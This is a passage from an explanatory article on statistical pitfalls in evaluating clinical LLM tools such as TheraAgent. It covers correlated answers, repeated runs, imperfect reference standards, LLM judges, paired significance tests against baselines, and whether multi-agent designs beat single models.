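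ρ depends on how many patients the tool got right on both outcomes, which Chen and colleagues don't report. The published counts are consistent with anything from 18 to 26 of the 35. ρ would be about 0.92 with 26 such patients and about −0.3 with 18, because in that case the tool would never have been wrong on both outcomes for the same patient. A positive value seems more likely, since both predictions come from the same profile and the same final LLM step. In any case, the number is worth publishing for its own sake, because the reported accuracy fits both a tool that is fully right about 51% of patients and one that is fully right about 74%, and those are quite different tools.

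A team with the individual results doesn't need to guess ρ. It can average each patient's answers and treat the patient as the unit of analysis, or calculate a clustered standard error, which estimates the correlation from the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the clustered standard error as a sliding scale between counting every answer separately and counting each group of answers once. It works less well in small tests, where Bowyer and colleagues found that a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own accuracy was the only method they compared that suited clustered data. Anglin shows that ordinary formulas need both the effective sample size and a multiplier larger than 1.96 that depends on the number of people. For 35 patients the multiplier is 2.03, so the intervals in the table are slightly too narrow.

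### 5,213 responses about 50 patients

The gap between the number of answers and the number of patients can be much larger. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,213 responses from seven models, all about the records of 50 patients from ten hospitals. Two of the models were versions of DeepSeek, an open-weight model that many Chinese hospitals use.

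Each model diagnosed 47 patients from their admission notes (the other three notes were too ambiguous) and answered 12 questions about each of the 50 discharge summaries. That makes 647 answers per model, or 4,529 altogether. The other 684 responses come from an experiment in which the researchers tried to get the models to write medical disinformation, so they don't measure accuracy on patients.

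The best model on the record questions was a reasoning version of GPT-4o, which got 555 of 600 right, or 92.5%. Here *m* is 12, so the interval depends heavily on the correlation, which Yang and colleagues don't give:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 600 | 90.1% to 94.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 286 | 88.9% to 95.0% |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 92 | 85.3% to 96.3% |
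| 1 | 12.0 | 50 | 81.8% to 97.1% |

A correlation near 1 is unlikely, because some of the questions are far easier than others. A model can copy out a patient's age correctly and still misjudge whether the patient needs urgent treatment. But even a correlation of 0.1 makes the effective sample size less than half the apparent one.

The diagnoses need no such correction, because each model made one per patient. The two best models each got 30 of 47 diagnoses fully right (64%), with a Wilson interval of 49.5% to 76.0%. The weakest got 21 fully right. Despite the 5,213 responses, Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in diagnostic accuracy among the seven models (*P* = .14).

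Adding patients also wouldn't fix the choice of questions. Every record came with the same 12 questions, six on extracting facts, four on summarizing and two on drawing inferences. The best model got 97.7% of the extraction questions right but only about 87% of the others. The same model would have scored lower overall if more of the questions had been about inference.

### Running the tool again

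LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so a tool can give different answers about the same record on different runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this "prediction variance" from the "data variance" that comes from which cases are in the test. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the formula for a test with *n* cases and *R* runs on each:

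variance of the accuracy = (*B* + *W*/*R*) / *n*

Some patients are easier than others, so the tool's chance of being right varies between patients. *B* is the variance of that chance across patients, and *W* is the average variance between runs on the same patient. Adding patients reduces the contribution of both to the uncertainty in the tool's measured accuracy, but adding runs per patient reduces only the contribution of *W*.

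The next table applies this to a tool that is right 77.1% of the time, as TheraAgent was on PSA response. With an assumed correlation of 0.75 between runs on the same patient, *B* is 0.132 and *W* is 0.044. The margins are 1.96 standard errors, in percentage points.

| Patients | Runs each | Answers | Correct margin | Margin if all answers were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1 | 35 | ±13.9 | ±13.9 |
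| 35 | 5 | 175 | ±12.4 | ±6.2 |
| 35 | 10 | 350 | ±12.2 | ±4.4 |
| 35 | 100 | 3,500 | ±12.1 | ±1.4 |
| 70 | 1 | 70 | ±9.8 | ±9.8 |

Seventy answers about 70 patients are therefore worth more than 3,500 answers about 35.

The assumed correlation is close to the median of 0.744 that Zhou and colleagues measured. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, under two prompts. About 80% of the time, a model passed a given problem on all five runs or failed it on all five, so there was little variation between runs to average out. Even an unlimited number of runs would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. These were programming tasks at a low temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is), so the figures for a clinical tool may differ. At a higher temperature, more of the variation would come from the runs, and repeating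 them would help more.

Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, measured how consistently ChatGPT models gave the same medical advice. They took 45 real symptom descriptions from a website where people ask doctors questions, and asked ten models whether each person needed emergency care, an ordinary appointment or only self-care. They ran each of three prompts ten times, which produced 13,500 answers. They measured the agreement between runs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With the plain prompt, kappa ranged from 0.69 to 0.96 across the models, with a median of 0.77, so the models mostly but not always repeated their advice.

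For GPT-4o with the plain prompt, the reported accuracy is 65.3%, with an interval of 60.8% to 69.6%. This is exactly the Wilson interval for 450 independent answers, but the answers came from only 45 cases. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.71, which suggests a value of about 0.7 for ρ. This is only a rough value because kappa measures agreement on the advice, not on whether it was right. If ρ is 0.7, the design effect is 7.3, the 450 answers carry as much information as about 62 independent ones, and the interval widens to 53% to 76%. Kopka and Feufel did account for the repetition when they tested their main question, whether prompts modelled on human decision-making improve accuracy.

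The emergency cases are a more extreme example. All ten models recognized them on all ten runs with the plain prompt, so the reported accuracy is 100%, with an interval of 98.2% to 100%. But those 200 answers are about only two people, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for two successes out of two is 16% to 100%. Kopka and Feufel warn against drawing any conclusion about safety from these cases.

A study with repeated runs can also make a model look better by counting a case as correct if any run was correct. GPT-4o gave the right advice at least once in ten runs for 77.8% of the cases, more than 12 points above its average accuracy. The higher figure helps show what the model is capable of, but average accuracy is a better guide to what a patient who asks once can expect.

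Repeated runs are still worth doing, because a doctor needs to know whether the tool would give the same answer again. Normand and colleagues ran their NHS medication-review tool ten times per patient. If it flagged a problem at first, it did so again 96.4% of the time, but if it found none, it repeated that result only 62.9% of the time. A doctor who saw a clean result would therefore often have seen a warning on another run.

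Yang and colleagues scored only the first answer, reasoning that doctors usually ask once. That is reasonable for measuring accuracy but leaves consistency unknown. Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs either, so we don't know how many of TheraAgent's 27 correct PSA predictions a second run would reproduce. Finding out would take little extra work. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs of their programming tasks were enough to estimate how much of the variation came from differences between runs.

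*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that adding cases, runs or prompt wordings reduces random error but doesn't remove the effects of the chosen model, temperature and scoring method. Evaluators can see those effects only by changing these choices and repeating the test.

### Partly right answers

TheraAgent's predictions are either right or wrong because the predicted event either happened or didn't, but many clinical answers are partly right. In the DeepSeek study, one version of GPT-4o gave a fully correct diagnosis for 21 of 47 patients, a partly correct one for 23 and a wrong one for 3. Its accuracy is 45% if only fully correct answers count and 94% if partly correct ones do too. Across all the models, the most common reason for partial credit was a missing condition, such as a diagnosis of heart failure that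 left out the patient's high blood pressure.

The NHS study shows the same problem at a larger scale. Normand and colleagues gave the coded records of 277 patients to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and asked it to find medication problems and propose a specific action for each patient who needed one. An experienced clinician then judged the output. The clinician found problems in 206 patients and none in the other 71.

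The tool flagged all 206 patients with problems, a sensitivity of 100% (interval 98.2% to 100%). It correctly raised no concern about 59 of the 71 patients without problems, a specificity of 83.1% (72.7% to 90.1%). But it identified all the problems correctly in only 121 of the 206 patients. Its answers for the other 85 were a mixture of right, wrong and missing problems. Among the 121, its proposed action was right for 71, partly right for 46 and wrong for 4. The table's counts at each level also include the 59 correct "no problem" answers.

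| What the tool had to get right | Patients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there was any problem | 265 of 277 | 95.7% |
| Exactly which problems there were | 180 of 277 | 65.0% |
| The problems and what to do about them | 130 of 277 | 46.9% |

The interval for the last figure is 41.1% to 52.8%, so sampling error can't explain the difference. A buyer who saw only the sensitivity and specificity would expect a much better tool than doctors would get.

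Of the 178 failures the team identified, 25 were factual errors, such as misidentifying the ingredients of a heart drug. In the other 153, the tool misjudged the situation. For example, it called a woman's 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg ramipril tablets a duplicate and advised stopping one, but her doctor had combined them because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. A clinician judged that about 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it, and one could have caused severe harm.

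### When the reference standard is wrong

The 46.9% figure also depends on one clinician's judgement. Normand and colleagues had hoped to use the records as the standard, but they proved useless for this. Medication changed within three months for 30.8% of patients whose medication reviews were coded as finding a problem, and for 30.2% of those whose reviews were coded as finding none.

The clinician also saw the tool's output while reviewing each patient, which may have pulled the judgements towards the tool's answers. To estimate this anchoring bias, the team looked at how often the tool repeated its own decisions across the ten repeated runs, and calculated that it should have agreed with the clinician at most about 87.8% of the time. The observed agreement was 95.7%, and they describe the 7.9-point difference as the minimum effect of anchoring.

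Anchoring is very plausible here, but its size is less certain. A tool's output can match the truth more often than two of its runs match each other. Suppose it flags a patient on 70% of runs, and the patient does have a problem. It is right 70% of the time, but two runs agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). So 87.8% isn't a true ceiling, and the bias could be smaller than 7.9 points. A second clinician who reviewed some of the patients without seeing the output would have given a better estimate, though Normand and colleagues explain that data access restrictions made it hard to add reviewers.

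Errors in the reference standard can raise or lower the measured accuracy. Suppose a tool and a reference standard are each right about 90 of 100 patients with a yes-or-no outcome. If their mistakes are unrelated, the standard is wrong about 9 of the 90 patients the tool got right, so these are counted as errors. It is also wrong about 1 of the 10 patients the tool got wrong, so that one is counted as correct. The measured accuracy is therefore 81 + 1 out of 100, or 82%. A perfect tool would score only 90% against this standard. But if the tool and the standard are wrong about the same 10 patients, the tool scores 100%.

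Anchoring makes the model and the reviewers more likely to share mistakes, and so does training the model on text by doctors with the same blind spots as the reviewers. Adding patients doesn't help, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong number.

TheraAgent's standard for a correct answer is better than most tools' because it comes from blood tests and dates. A small measurement error could still change the label of a patient near the cut-off, since a 51% fall in PSA counts as a response and a 49% fall doesn't.

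When the standard is a human opinion, careful researchers check it before the test and measure disagreement afterwards. In the DeepSeek study, two specialists reviewed each admission diagnosis without seeing what happened later, and corrected it if they agreed it was wrong. Two doctors who didn't know which model had written an answer then marked each one, and a third helped settle disagreements. The kappa between markers was 0.85 for the record questions, which is high. But if each marker accepted 90% of the answers, they still disagreed on about 16 of 600 answers (2.7%). The best model made only 45 errors in 600, so how the doctors settled those disagreements could change its error rate noticeably.

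When it isn't clear that the human is right and the tool wrong, Anglin suggests measuring agreement instead of accuracy, separately for positive and negative answers. Positive agreement has the same formula as F1, and negative agreement is F1 with the labels swapped. For whether a patient in the NHS study had any problem, positive agreement is 412/424, or 97.2%, and negative agreement is 118/130, or 90.8%. Both calculations use the tool's and the clinician's answers in the same way, so they don't imply that the clinician was always right.

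### LLM judges

Marking takes doctors so long that many teams now use another LLM, called an LLM judge. Normand and colleagues built an answer key from the clinician's feedback, then used an LLM judge to score their repeated runs. The judge's scores varied little when it marked the same output again, with a standard deviation of 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.192 for the tool's own runs.

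But a judge can make the same mistake every time, so its repeated judgements are correlated and asking it again adds little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses the design effect to calculate how many independent judgements the repeated ones are worth. If the correlation, ρ, is 0.7, ten judgements are worth about 1.4 independent ones.

Arawjo shows that good agreement with human markers on a sample of answers, the usual defence of an LLM judge, isn't enough to justify statistical tests on the judge's raw scores. When two tools don't really differ, a test at the usual threshold should find a difference only 5% of the time. In his simulations with biased judges, the false-positive rate was much higher. For scores on a five-point scale, it was highest when agreement with humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost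 perfect". For yes-or-no scores, higher agreement reduced the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

This seems backwards, but a bias in the judge could plausibly explain it. Suppose a judge slightly prefers longer answers, and one tool writes longer answers than another. Erratic scoring would hide this preference, so it shows up more clearly as a difference between the tools when the judge is otherwise accurate. The preference barely affects overall agreement, because the judge still ranks most answers much as a human would.

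In an example from Arawjo, six LLM judges scored 860 real essays on four topics by students learning English. The average of their scores agreed well with trained human raters on a random sample of 30 essays per topic (a weighted kappa of 0.66). The judges' scores showed a highly significant difference in quality between the topics (*p* = 0.0002), but the human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.47). The judges had mainly been too generous to essays on one topic.

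The remedy is prediction-powered inference, a method that uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of machine scores. For an average, the simplest version is

corrected average = average judge score on all answers + average of (human score − judge score) on the labelled answers

Suppose a judge accepts 88% of a tool's answers about 500 different patients. Doctors mark a random 50 of these answers and accept 41, while the judge accepted 45 of the same 50. The judge accepted 4 too many out of 50, or 8 percentage points, and subtracting this from 88% gives a corrected accuracy of 80%.

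The method also widens the final interval to account for uncertainty in the correction. If the doctors rejected five answers that the judge accepted and accepted one that it rejected, the margin is about ±10 points, compared with ±3 from the judge's raw scores and about ±11 from the doctors' 50 marks alone. The judge's other 450 marks add only a little information in this example. A refinement that Arawjo uses gives the judge less weight when its marks are less informative.

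How much a judge helps depends on ρ², here the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones. With *L* human labels out of *N* answers,

effective number of labels = *L* / (1 − ρ² × (1 − *L*/*N*))

If ρ² is 0.4, which Arawjo recommends as a minimum, 30 human labels and 300 judged answers are worth about 47 human labels. If ρ² is below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. The software reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo advises at least 30 for each tool or condition compared. The team has to choose the labelled answers at random and mustn't use them to improve the judge, since the judge would then look more accurate on those answers than on the rest. The human labels also have to be accurate, because the correction treats them as correct.

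For a cohort of 35, using the judge adds almost nothing. If doctors label 30 answers and ρ² is 0.4, the judge's marks on the other five would raise the effective number of labels from 30 to about 32, so the doctors might as well mark all 35.

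## Whether the tool beats its baselines

Chen and colleagues say that TheraAgent is more accurate than seven other methods on the same 35 patients. They report no statistical tests, and the table gives only totals. But the totals limit the possible results for individual patients, so a reader can still check much of the claim. The p-values for TheraAgent in this section are calculated from those totals.

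### A baseline that always says yes

The simplest baseline is a constant predictor, which gives every patient the same answer. The TheraAgent table doesn't include one, but the outcome counts determine its scores. A program that always answered "yes" would be right about the 18 patients whose PSA responded (51.4%) and the 22 who survived past twelve months (62.9%), for an accuracy of 57.1% across both outcomes.

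The next table compares the tool with all the published methods, including three not yet described. One asks GPT-4o to reason step by step, self-consistency asks it several times and takes a vote, and MedAgents has several copies of the model discuss the case in different medical roles. The last column comes from the confusion matrices, recovered as before by assuming that every patient got an answer. The true number of survivors was 22.

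| Method | Overall accuracy | Survival accuracy | Survival F1 | Patients predicted to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 57.1% | 62.9% | 77.2% | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 48.6% | 43.8% | 10 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 52.9% | 48.6% | 40.0% | 8 |
| GPT-4o, self-consistency | 47.1% | 54.3% | 42.9% | 6 |
| GPT-4o with RAG | 65.7% | 65.7% | 70.0% | 18 |
| MedAgents | 54.3% | 60.0% | 72.0% | 28 |
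| MDAgents | 62.9% | 65.7% | 70.6% | no exact match |
| MedAgent-Pro | 57.1% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 20 |
| TheraAgent | 75.7% | 74.3% | 82.9% | no exact match |

The constant predictor beats four of the seven baselines on overall accuracy and ties with MedAgent-Pro. The other two, GPT-4o with RAG and MDAgents, get six and four more of the 70 predictions right, respectively. The constant predictor beats all seven on survival F1. TheraAgent is correct for nine more patients than the constant predictor on PSA response and four more on survival.

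Plain GPT-4o did so badly partly because it was far too pessimistic, predicting survival for only 10 patients (last column). Telling it in the prompt how often patients usually do well might have fixed much of this without any agents, so TheraAgent's 27-point lead over plain GPT-4o is weak evidence that the agents helped.

Methods can also err in the other direction, by predicting the positive outcome too often. By the same reconstruction, MedAgents predicted a PSA response for 30 of the 35 patients and correctly identified only 2 of the 17 who didn't respond. *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026) reports that a single-agent system for predicting hospital deaths had a sensitivity of 94.7% and a specificity of 23.7%, and calls the system "a near-all-positive predictor".

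Ideally, the constant answer should come from earlier patients, because nobody knows a cohort's most common outcome before the test. For PSA response, the two large trials don't settle which answer to use, since 46% of patients responded in one and 66% in the other. The choice hardly matters here, because always answering "no" would have been correct for 17 patients instead of 18.

A constant predictor is useless to a doctor because it gives every patient the same answer, so a tool should at least beat it. Reporting balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, makes this easier to check because a constant predictor always scores 50%.

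### Points and per cent

The improvement of "over 20%" on MDAgents and MedAgent-Pro in the abstract is probably relative. TheraAgent made 53 correct predictions out of 70, MDAgents made 44 and MedAgent-Pro made 40, so the relative gains are 20% and 33%.

Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues put the lead over the same two systems at "over 13%". This must mean percentage points, although the lead over MDAgents is slightly smaller (9 of 70 predictions, or 12.9 points). Their "27.1% improvement" over GPT-4o is also in points, and the relative gain there would be 56%. The paper therefore uses the percent sign for both percentage points and relative gains. TheraAgent's nine extra correct predictions over MDAgents could also be described as 35% fewer errors (17 instead of 26).

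Relative gains are most misleading when the baseline is very low. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) tested an agent system on a set of extremely hard biomedical questions. It scored 8.6%, and the model it was built on scored 5.0%. That is a relative gain of 72% but only 3.6 points, and they found no significant differences among the systems on that test. They report the gain in points, but a relative gain is also fine if the paper labels it as one, as the abstract of *AgentClinic*, a benchmark of simulated consultations, does with "up to 92% relative improvements".

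### Comparing two methods on the same patients

TheraAgent was right on PSA response for 27 patients, and GPT-4o with RAG was right for 23. Their Wilson intervals, 61% to 88% and 49% to 79%, overlap a good deal, but that doesn't settle which method is better, because both were tested on the same patients. If a patient's record is easy, both methods will probably be right, which doesn't help to compare them. The comparison depends only on the discordant patients, those whom one method gets right and the other wrong.

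Let *b* be the number of patients only the tool got right and *c* the number only the baseline got right. If the two methods were equally accurate, each discordant patient would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test asks how often fair coins would give a split at least as uneven as the real one. With *m* = *b* + *c* discordant patients and *b* larger than *c*,

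*p* = 2 × (probability of *b* or more heads in *m* tosses)

Suppose TheraAgent alone was right about six patients and RAG alone about two. If the methods were equally accurate, each of these eight patients would be like a fair coin toss, with heads meaning that TheraAgent was right. Of the 256 possible sequences of eight tosses, 28 have six heads, 8 have seven and 1 has eight, for a total of 37. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in RAG's favour gives *p* = 2 × 37/256 = 0.29. Equally accurate methods would therefore split the eight patients at least this unevenly 29% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant if *p* is below 0.05.

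Chen and colleagues don't publish *b* and *c*, but *b* − *c* must equal the difference between the totals, 27 − 23 = 4. The smallest possible *p* is 2/16, or 0.125, from a split of 4 to 0, and *p* rises as *c* increases. TheraAgent was wrong about only eight patients, so *c* can't be above 8, and a split of 12 to 8 gives 0.50. So *p* is between 0.125 and 0.50, and the gain over RAG on PSA response isn't significant whatever the individual results were.

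| Baseline | PSA response, correct | Possible *p* | Survival, correct | Possible *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 v 17 | 0.002 to 0.08 | 26 v 17 | 0.004 to 0.12 |
| GPT-4o with RAG | 27 v 23 | 0.125 to 0.50 | 26 v 23 | 0.25 to 0.66 |
| MDAgents | 27 v 21 | 0.03 to 0.29 | 26 v 23 | 0.25 to 0.66 |
| MedAgent-Pro | 27 v 19 | 0.008 to 0.15 | 26 v 21 | 0.06 to 0.40 |

The tool's advantage over MDAgents on PSA response is significant (*p* < 0.05) only if the patients on whom the two differed split 6 to 0 in the tool's favor. If MDAgents did better on even one patient, the split would be 7 to 1 and *p* would be 0.07. The gain over plain GPT-4o is much more likely to hold. It is significant for PSA response if GPT-4o did better on at most five patients, and for survival if it did better on at most four.

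The constant predictor is a special case because it always predicts a good outcome, so we know exactly which patients it got right. The tool beats it on each bad outcome the tool correctly predicted and loses to it on each good outcome the tool missed. For survival, the three possible confusion matrices from earlier give win-loss splits of 4 to 0, 5 to 1 and 9 to 5, with *p*-values of 0.125, 0.22 and 0.42. TheraAgent therefore hasn't shown that it predicts survival better than the constant predictor. For PSA response, the gain is probably real, with a split of 10 to 1 (*p* = 0.01) under the nearest matrix and 14 to 5 (*p* = 0.06) if two patients went unanswered.

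Combining the two outcomes could strengthen the evidence that TheraAgent beats its baselines. An analyst could subtract the baseline's number of correct predictions from TheraAgent's for each patient, then repeatedly swap the two methods' results for randomly chosen patients and count how often the total difference is at least as large as the observed one. Swapping both of a patient's predictions together avoids treating the 70 predictions as independent, which would overstate the precision. In the most favourable case that the published totals allow, seven patients each have one more correct prediction with TheraAgent than with RAG, no patient has fewer, and *p* is 0.016.

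All of this uncertainty would disappear if the team published a file with 35 rows and a tick or cross for each method and outcome. The same file would give an interval for the size of the gain, which is more useful than a *p*-value. With *n* patients, the standard error of the gain is

√( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*

If the split against RAG was 7 to 3, TheraAgent's gain is 11.4 points, with a rough 95% interval from −6 to 29 points, so it might be slightly worse than the baseline or much better.

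### Fourteen comparisons at once

Seven baselines and two outcomes make 14 comparisons. If TheraAgent were no better than any baseline and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 could be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The real chance is lower because all the comparisons use the same TheraAgent answers, but it's still well above 5%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons (here 0.05/14 = 0.0036). Holm's method is slightly less strict. It multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05.

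*Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) is a properly analysed paired comparison of three tools on the same 60 case descriptions. OpenEvidence put the exact diagnosis first in 35.0% of cases, ChatGPT-5 Thinking in 26.7% and Prof. Valmed in 23.3%. Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's to three or more methods, showed a significant difference among the three (*p* = 0.001). But after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, no pair differed significantly (the smallest *p*-value was 0.065). Kremer and colleagues conclude that the tools performed broadly alike, but they warn that the study may have been too small to detect modest differences, so the result is not evidence that the tools are equal.

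In the TheraAgent table, only one of the 14 comparisons must have a *p*-value below 0.05 whatever the individual patients' results were. That comparison is with self-consistency on PSA response (27 v 14 correct, *p* at most 0.024). Self-consistency was right about only 40% of patients, so beating it isn't much of an achievement. Five comparisons can't have a *p*-value below 0.05. The caption says TheraAgent "significantly outperforms all baselines", which makes sense only if "significantly" has its everyday meaning, not its statistical one.

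### What removing a component shows

Chen and colleagues ran an ablation study, in which they removed one component at a time. They report the results as percentages, which look more reliable than the counts they are based on.

| Version | PSA response correct | Survival correct | Total of 70 | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TheraAgent | 27 | 26 | 53 | |
| Without the expert agents | 22 | 24 | 46 | 7 |
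| Without the memory | 24 | 25 | 49 | 4 |
| Without the trial evidence | 25 | 26 | 51 | 2 |

The trial evidence contributes 2 of the 70 predictions, both on PSA response. No component can have a significant effect on either outcome under McNemar's test, because even the largest difference, five patients on PSA response without the expert agents, has a *p*-value of at least 0.06. Rerunning the full tool could also change two predictions.

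Chen and colleagues may be right that all three components contribute, but the data would look much the same if one of them did nothing. Of the three, the trial evidence has the weakest support on real patients, although they credit it with the tool's biggest success on the synthetic ones. They report no ablation on the 400 synthetic cases, where the larger sample would have made small effects easier to see.

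TheraAgent got 19 more predictions right than plain GPT-4o, but the losses from removing each of its three components add up to only 13. The totals can differ because each ablation measures what a component adds when the others are still there, and if two components do similar work, one can partly make up for the loss of the other. Without its expert agents, TheraAgent got 46 predictions right, the same number as GPT-4o with RAG. This may be because the memory helps only when the profile used to search it is good.

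*Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction*, the mortality study with the near-constant predictor, shows a similar pattern. Dividing the work among several agents produced most of the gain, while retrieving medical knowledge made almost no difference. So TheraAgent's ranking of its components is plausible, but 35 patients are too few to establish it.

### Why significant gains from small tests are too large

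Suppose a tool's true gain over a baseline is 5 points and the two disagree on 30% of patients, with only the tool right for 17.5% and only the baseline right for 12.5%. In a test on 35 patients, the standard error of the gain is about √(0.30/35), or 9.3 points, so the observed gain must be about 18 points (1.96 × 9.3) to be significant. A test that measured the gain correctly, at 5 points, would therefore count as failing to show that the tool beats the baseline.

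The exact figures come from the binomial distribution. The smallest gain that can reach significance on McNemar's exact test is six patients, or 17 percentage points, and only if there was no patient the baseline got right and the tool got wrong. The tool comes out significantly better in about 4% of tests like this, and the average gain in those tests is 24 points, nearly five times the true gain. About one significant result in 17 favours the baseline, even though the baseline is worse.

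If journals and readers pay more attention to significant results, the gains they see from small studies will be too large on average, even if nobody is dishonest. Trying many versions of a tool on the same patients is a separate problem that exaggerates the gain further.

A small study can still detect a large gain. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, a narrative review, describes a test by Goodell and colleagues in which LLM agents did clinical calculations. Giving the GPT-based agents purpose-built calculators cut wrong answers from 64% to 4.8%. If the errors with and without calculators were unrelated, a test on 35 cases would give about 21 that the agents got right only with calculators and about 1 that they got right only without them, for a *p*-value of about 0.00001.

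With a true gain of 20 points and the same 30% disagreement, 35 patients would be enough about half the time. So a reader needs to judge how large a gain is plausible. A 20-point gain is more plausible from a calculator, which fixes one specific weakness in an obvious way, than from dividing the same records among several copies of the same model. Larger tests of dividing records this way have mostly found smaller gains.

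### Whether the baselines had a fair chance

A paired test can show that one method beat another, but not that the comparison was fair. TheraAgent was designed for this treatment, while MDAgents, MedAgents and MedAgent-Pro are general medical systems. Chen and colleagues attribute those systems' weaker results partly to a lack of specialist knowledge. Among the baselines, only the RAG one had the 23 publications, and none appears to have had the outcomes of similar past patients, which TheraAgent gets from its memory.

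The comparison between TheraAgent and MDAgents changes both the information and the design, so it can't show which accounts for TheraAgent's advantage. A fairer baseline would be GPT-4o given the same publications and the same five similar cases in one long prompt. If TheraAgent still did better, the advantage would be due to its agents; otherwise, a hospital could get most of the benefit from a much simpler tool.

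Prompt tuning can also affect the comparison. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a general agent system called OpenManus diagnosed 48.1% of simulated patients correctly. Adding a prompt that told it to act as a physician's assistant was alone enough to raise this to 56.5%. A team that tunes its own prompts but runs the baselines as downloaded could therefore produce a similar gain without a better design. Chen and colleagues don't say how much work went into the baselines' prompts.

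A baseline can also fail for reasons that have little to do with medicine. GPT-4.1 got only 3.3% of cases right in another part of Liu and colleagues' study, where the simulated consultations included images. It gave no final diagnosis within the allowed number of turns in 93.3% of the cases. When a baseline scores that low, readers should check whether it was answering at all.

### Multi-agent systems against single models

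TheraAgent makes at least five model calls per patient, while plain GPT-4o makes one. Extra calls can improve accuracy even if no agent reads another's work, because a vote among several independent answers is often more accurate than one answer. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, point out that medical multi-agent systems usually change several things at once, including the number of answers, the prompts, the amount of context and sometimes the retrieved documents. A gain over a single call doesn't show which change caused it.

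The broadest check is by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, who reanalysed nine published studies of multi-agent systems. In 123 comparisons, the multi-agent system beat a single call and was also tested against a baseline that sampled several answers. Against that baseline, 53 of the gains (43%) disappeared. Across all comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, the multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 points less accurate. But six of the nine studies were designed to question multi-agent systems, and none of the tests was chosen to represent clinical work, so 43% isn't an estimate for medical tools.

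Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a rule for comparing systems with unequal computing budgets. Beating a baseline shows that a multi-agent design helps only if the baseline used at least as much computation. A baseline that does at least as well with no more computation is enough to show that the design doesn't help.

TheraAgent's self-consistency baseline partly addresses this problem. It sampled GPT-4o several times and still got only 47.1% overall, so extra calls to the plain prompt didn't help. But voting can't correct an error that most of the samples share, and GPT-4o's tendency to underpredict survival seems to have been such an error. Self-consistency predicted survival for six patients, even fewer than a single call did. Sampling GPT-4o with RAG several times would be a more informative control. Chen and colleagues don't report how many samples or tokens (the units of text a model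 reads and writes) each method used.

Information theory gives a reason to doubt that dividing a record among agents helps. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that an agent's summary of a record can't contain more information about the right answer than the record does. A single model that made perfect use of the whole record would therefore do at least as well as one that saw only the agents' summaries. Tran and Kiela then gave a single model and multi-agent systems the same budget of reasoning tokens on general-knowledge questions that take several steps. The single model was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

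But real models use their context imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect multi-agent designs to catch up when that context is long or noisy. This is the best argument for TheraAgent's design, since hospital records are both. The mortality study supports this argument. Adding retrieved medical knowledge to a single agent's prompt lowered F1 from 58.3% to 37.7%, and examples of similar patients helped only after the system gave them to separate agents.

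Splitting evidence between agents can also sharply reduce accuracy. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, five copies of a small model each saw only some of the clues to a four-option question. After discussion, they got 18.2% right, below the 25% expected from random guessing. One copy with all the clues got 92.5% right, using about a thirtieth of the tokens. The agents rarely shared all their private clues. TheraAgent's agents have fixed lists of facts to extract, which should reduce this problem, but facts missing from the lists could still get lost.

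Results from medicine are mixed:

- Liu and colleagues' best agent system diagnosed 60.3% of simulated patients correctly, compared with 51.4% for its underlying model. The difference wasn't significant, and the agents used more than eleven times as many tokens. On 862 difficult exam questions, a smaller gain (30.3% v 23.2%) was significant, at about a hundred times the tokens.
- *ClinicalAgents* (2026) describes a system that beat a vote over seven samples by 5.2 points with about 22% of the tokens. Both used GPT-5.2. This is the right kind of comparison and good evidence that agents can help, although the system's own developers ran it.
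- *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026) found that agents and tools improved the advice in some settings but not in others, and sometimes introduced new kinds of failure.

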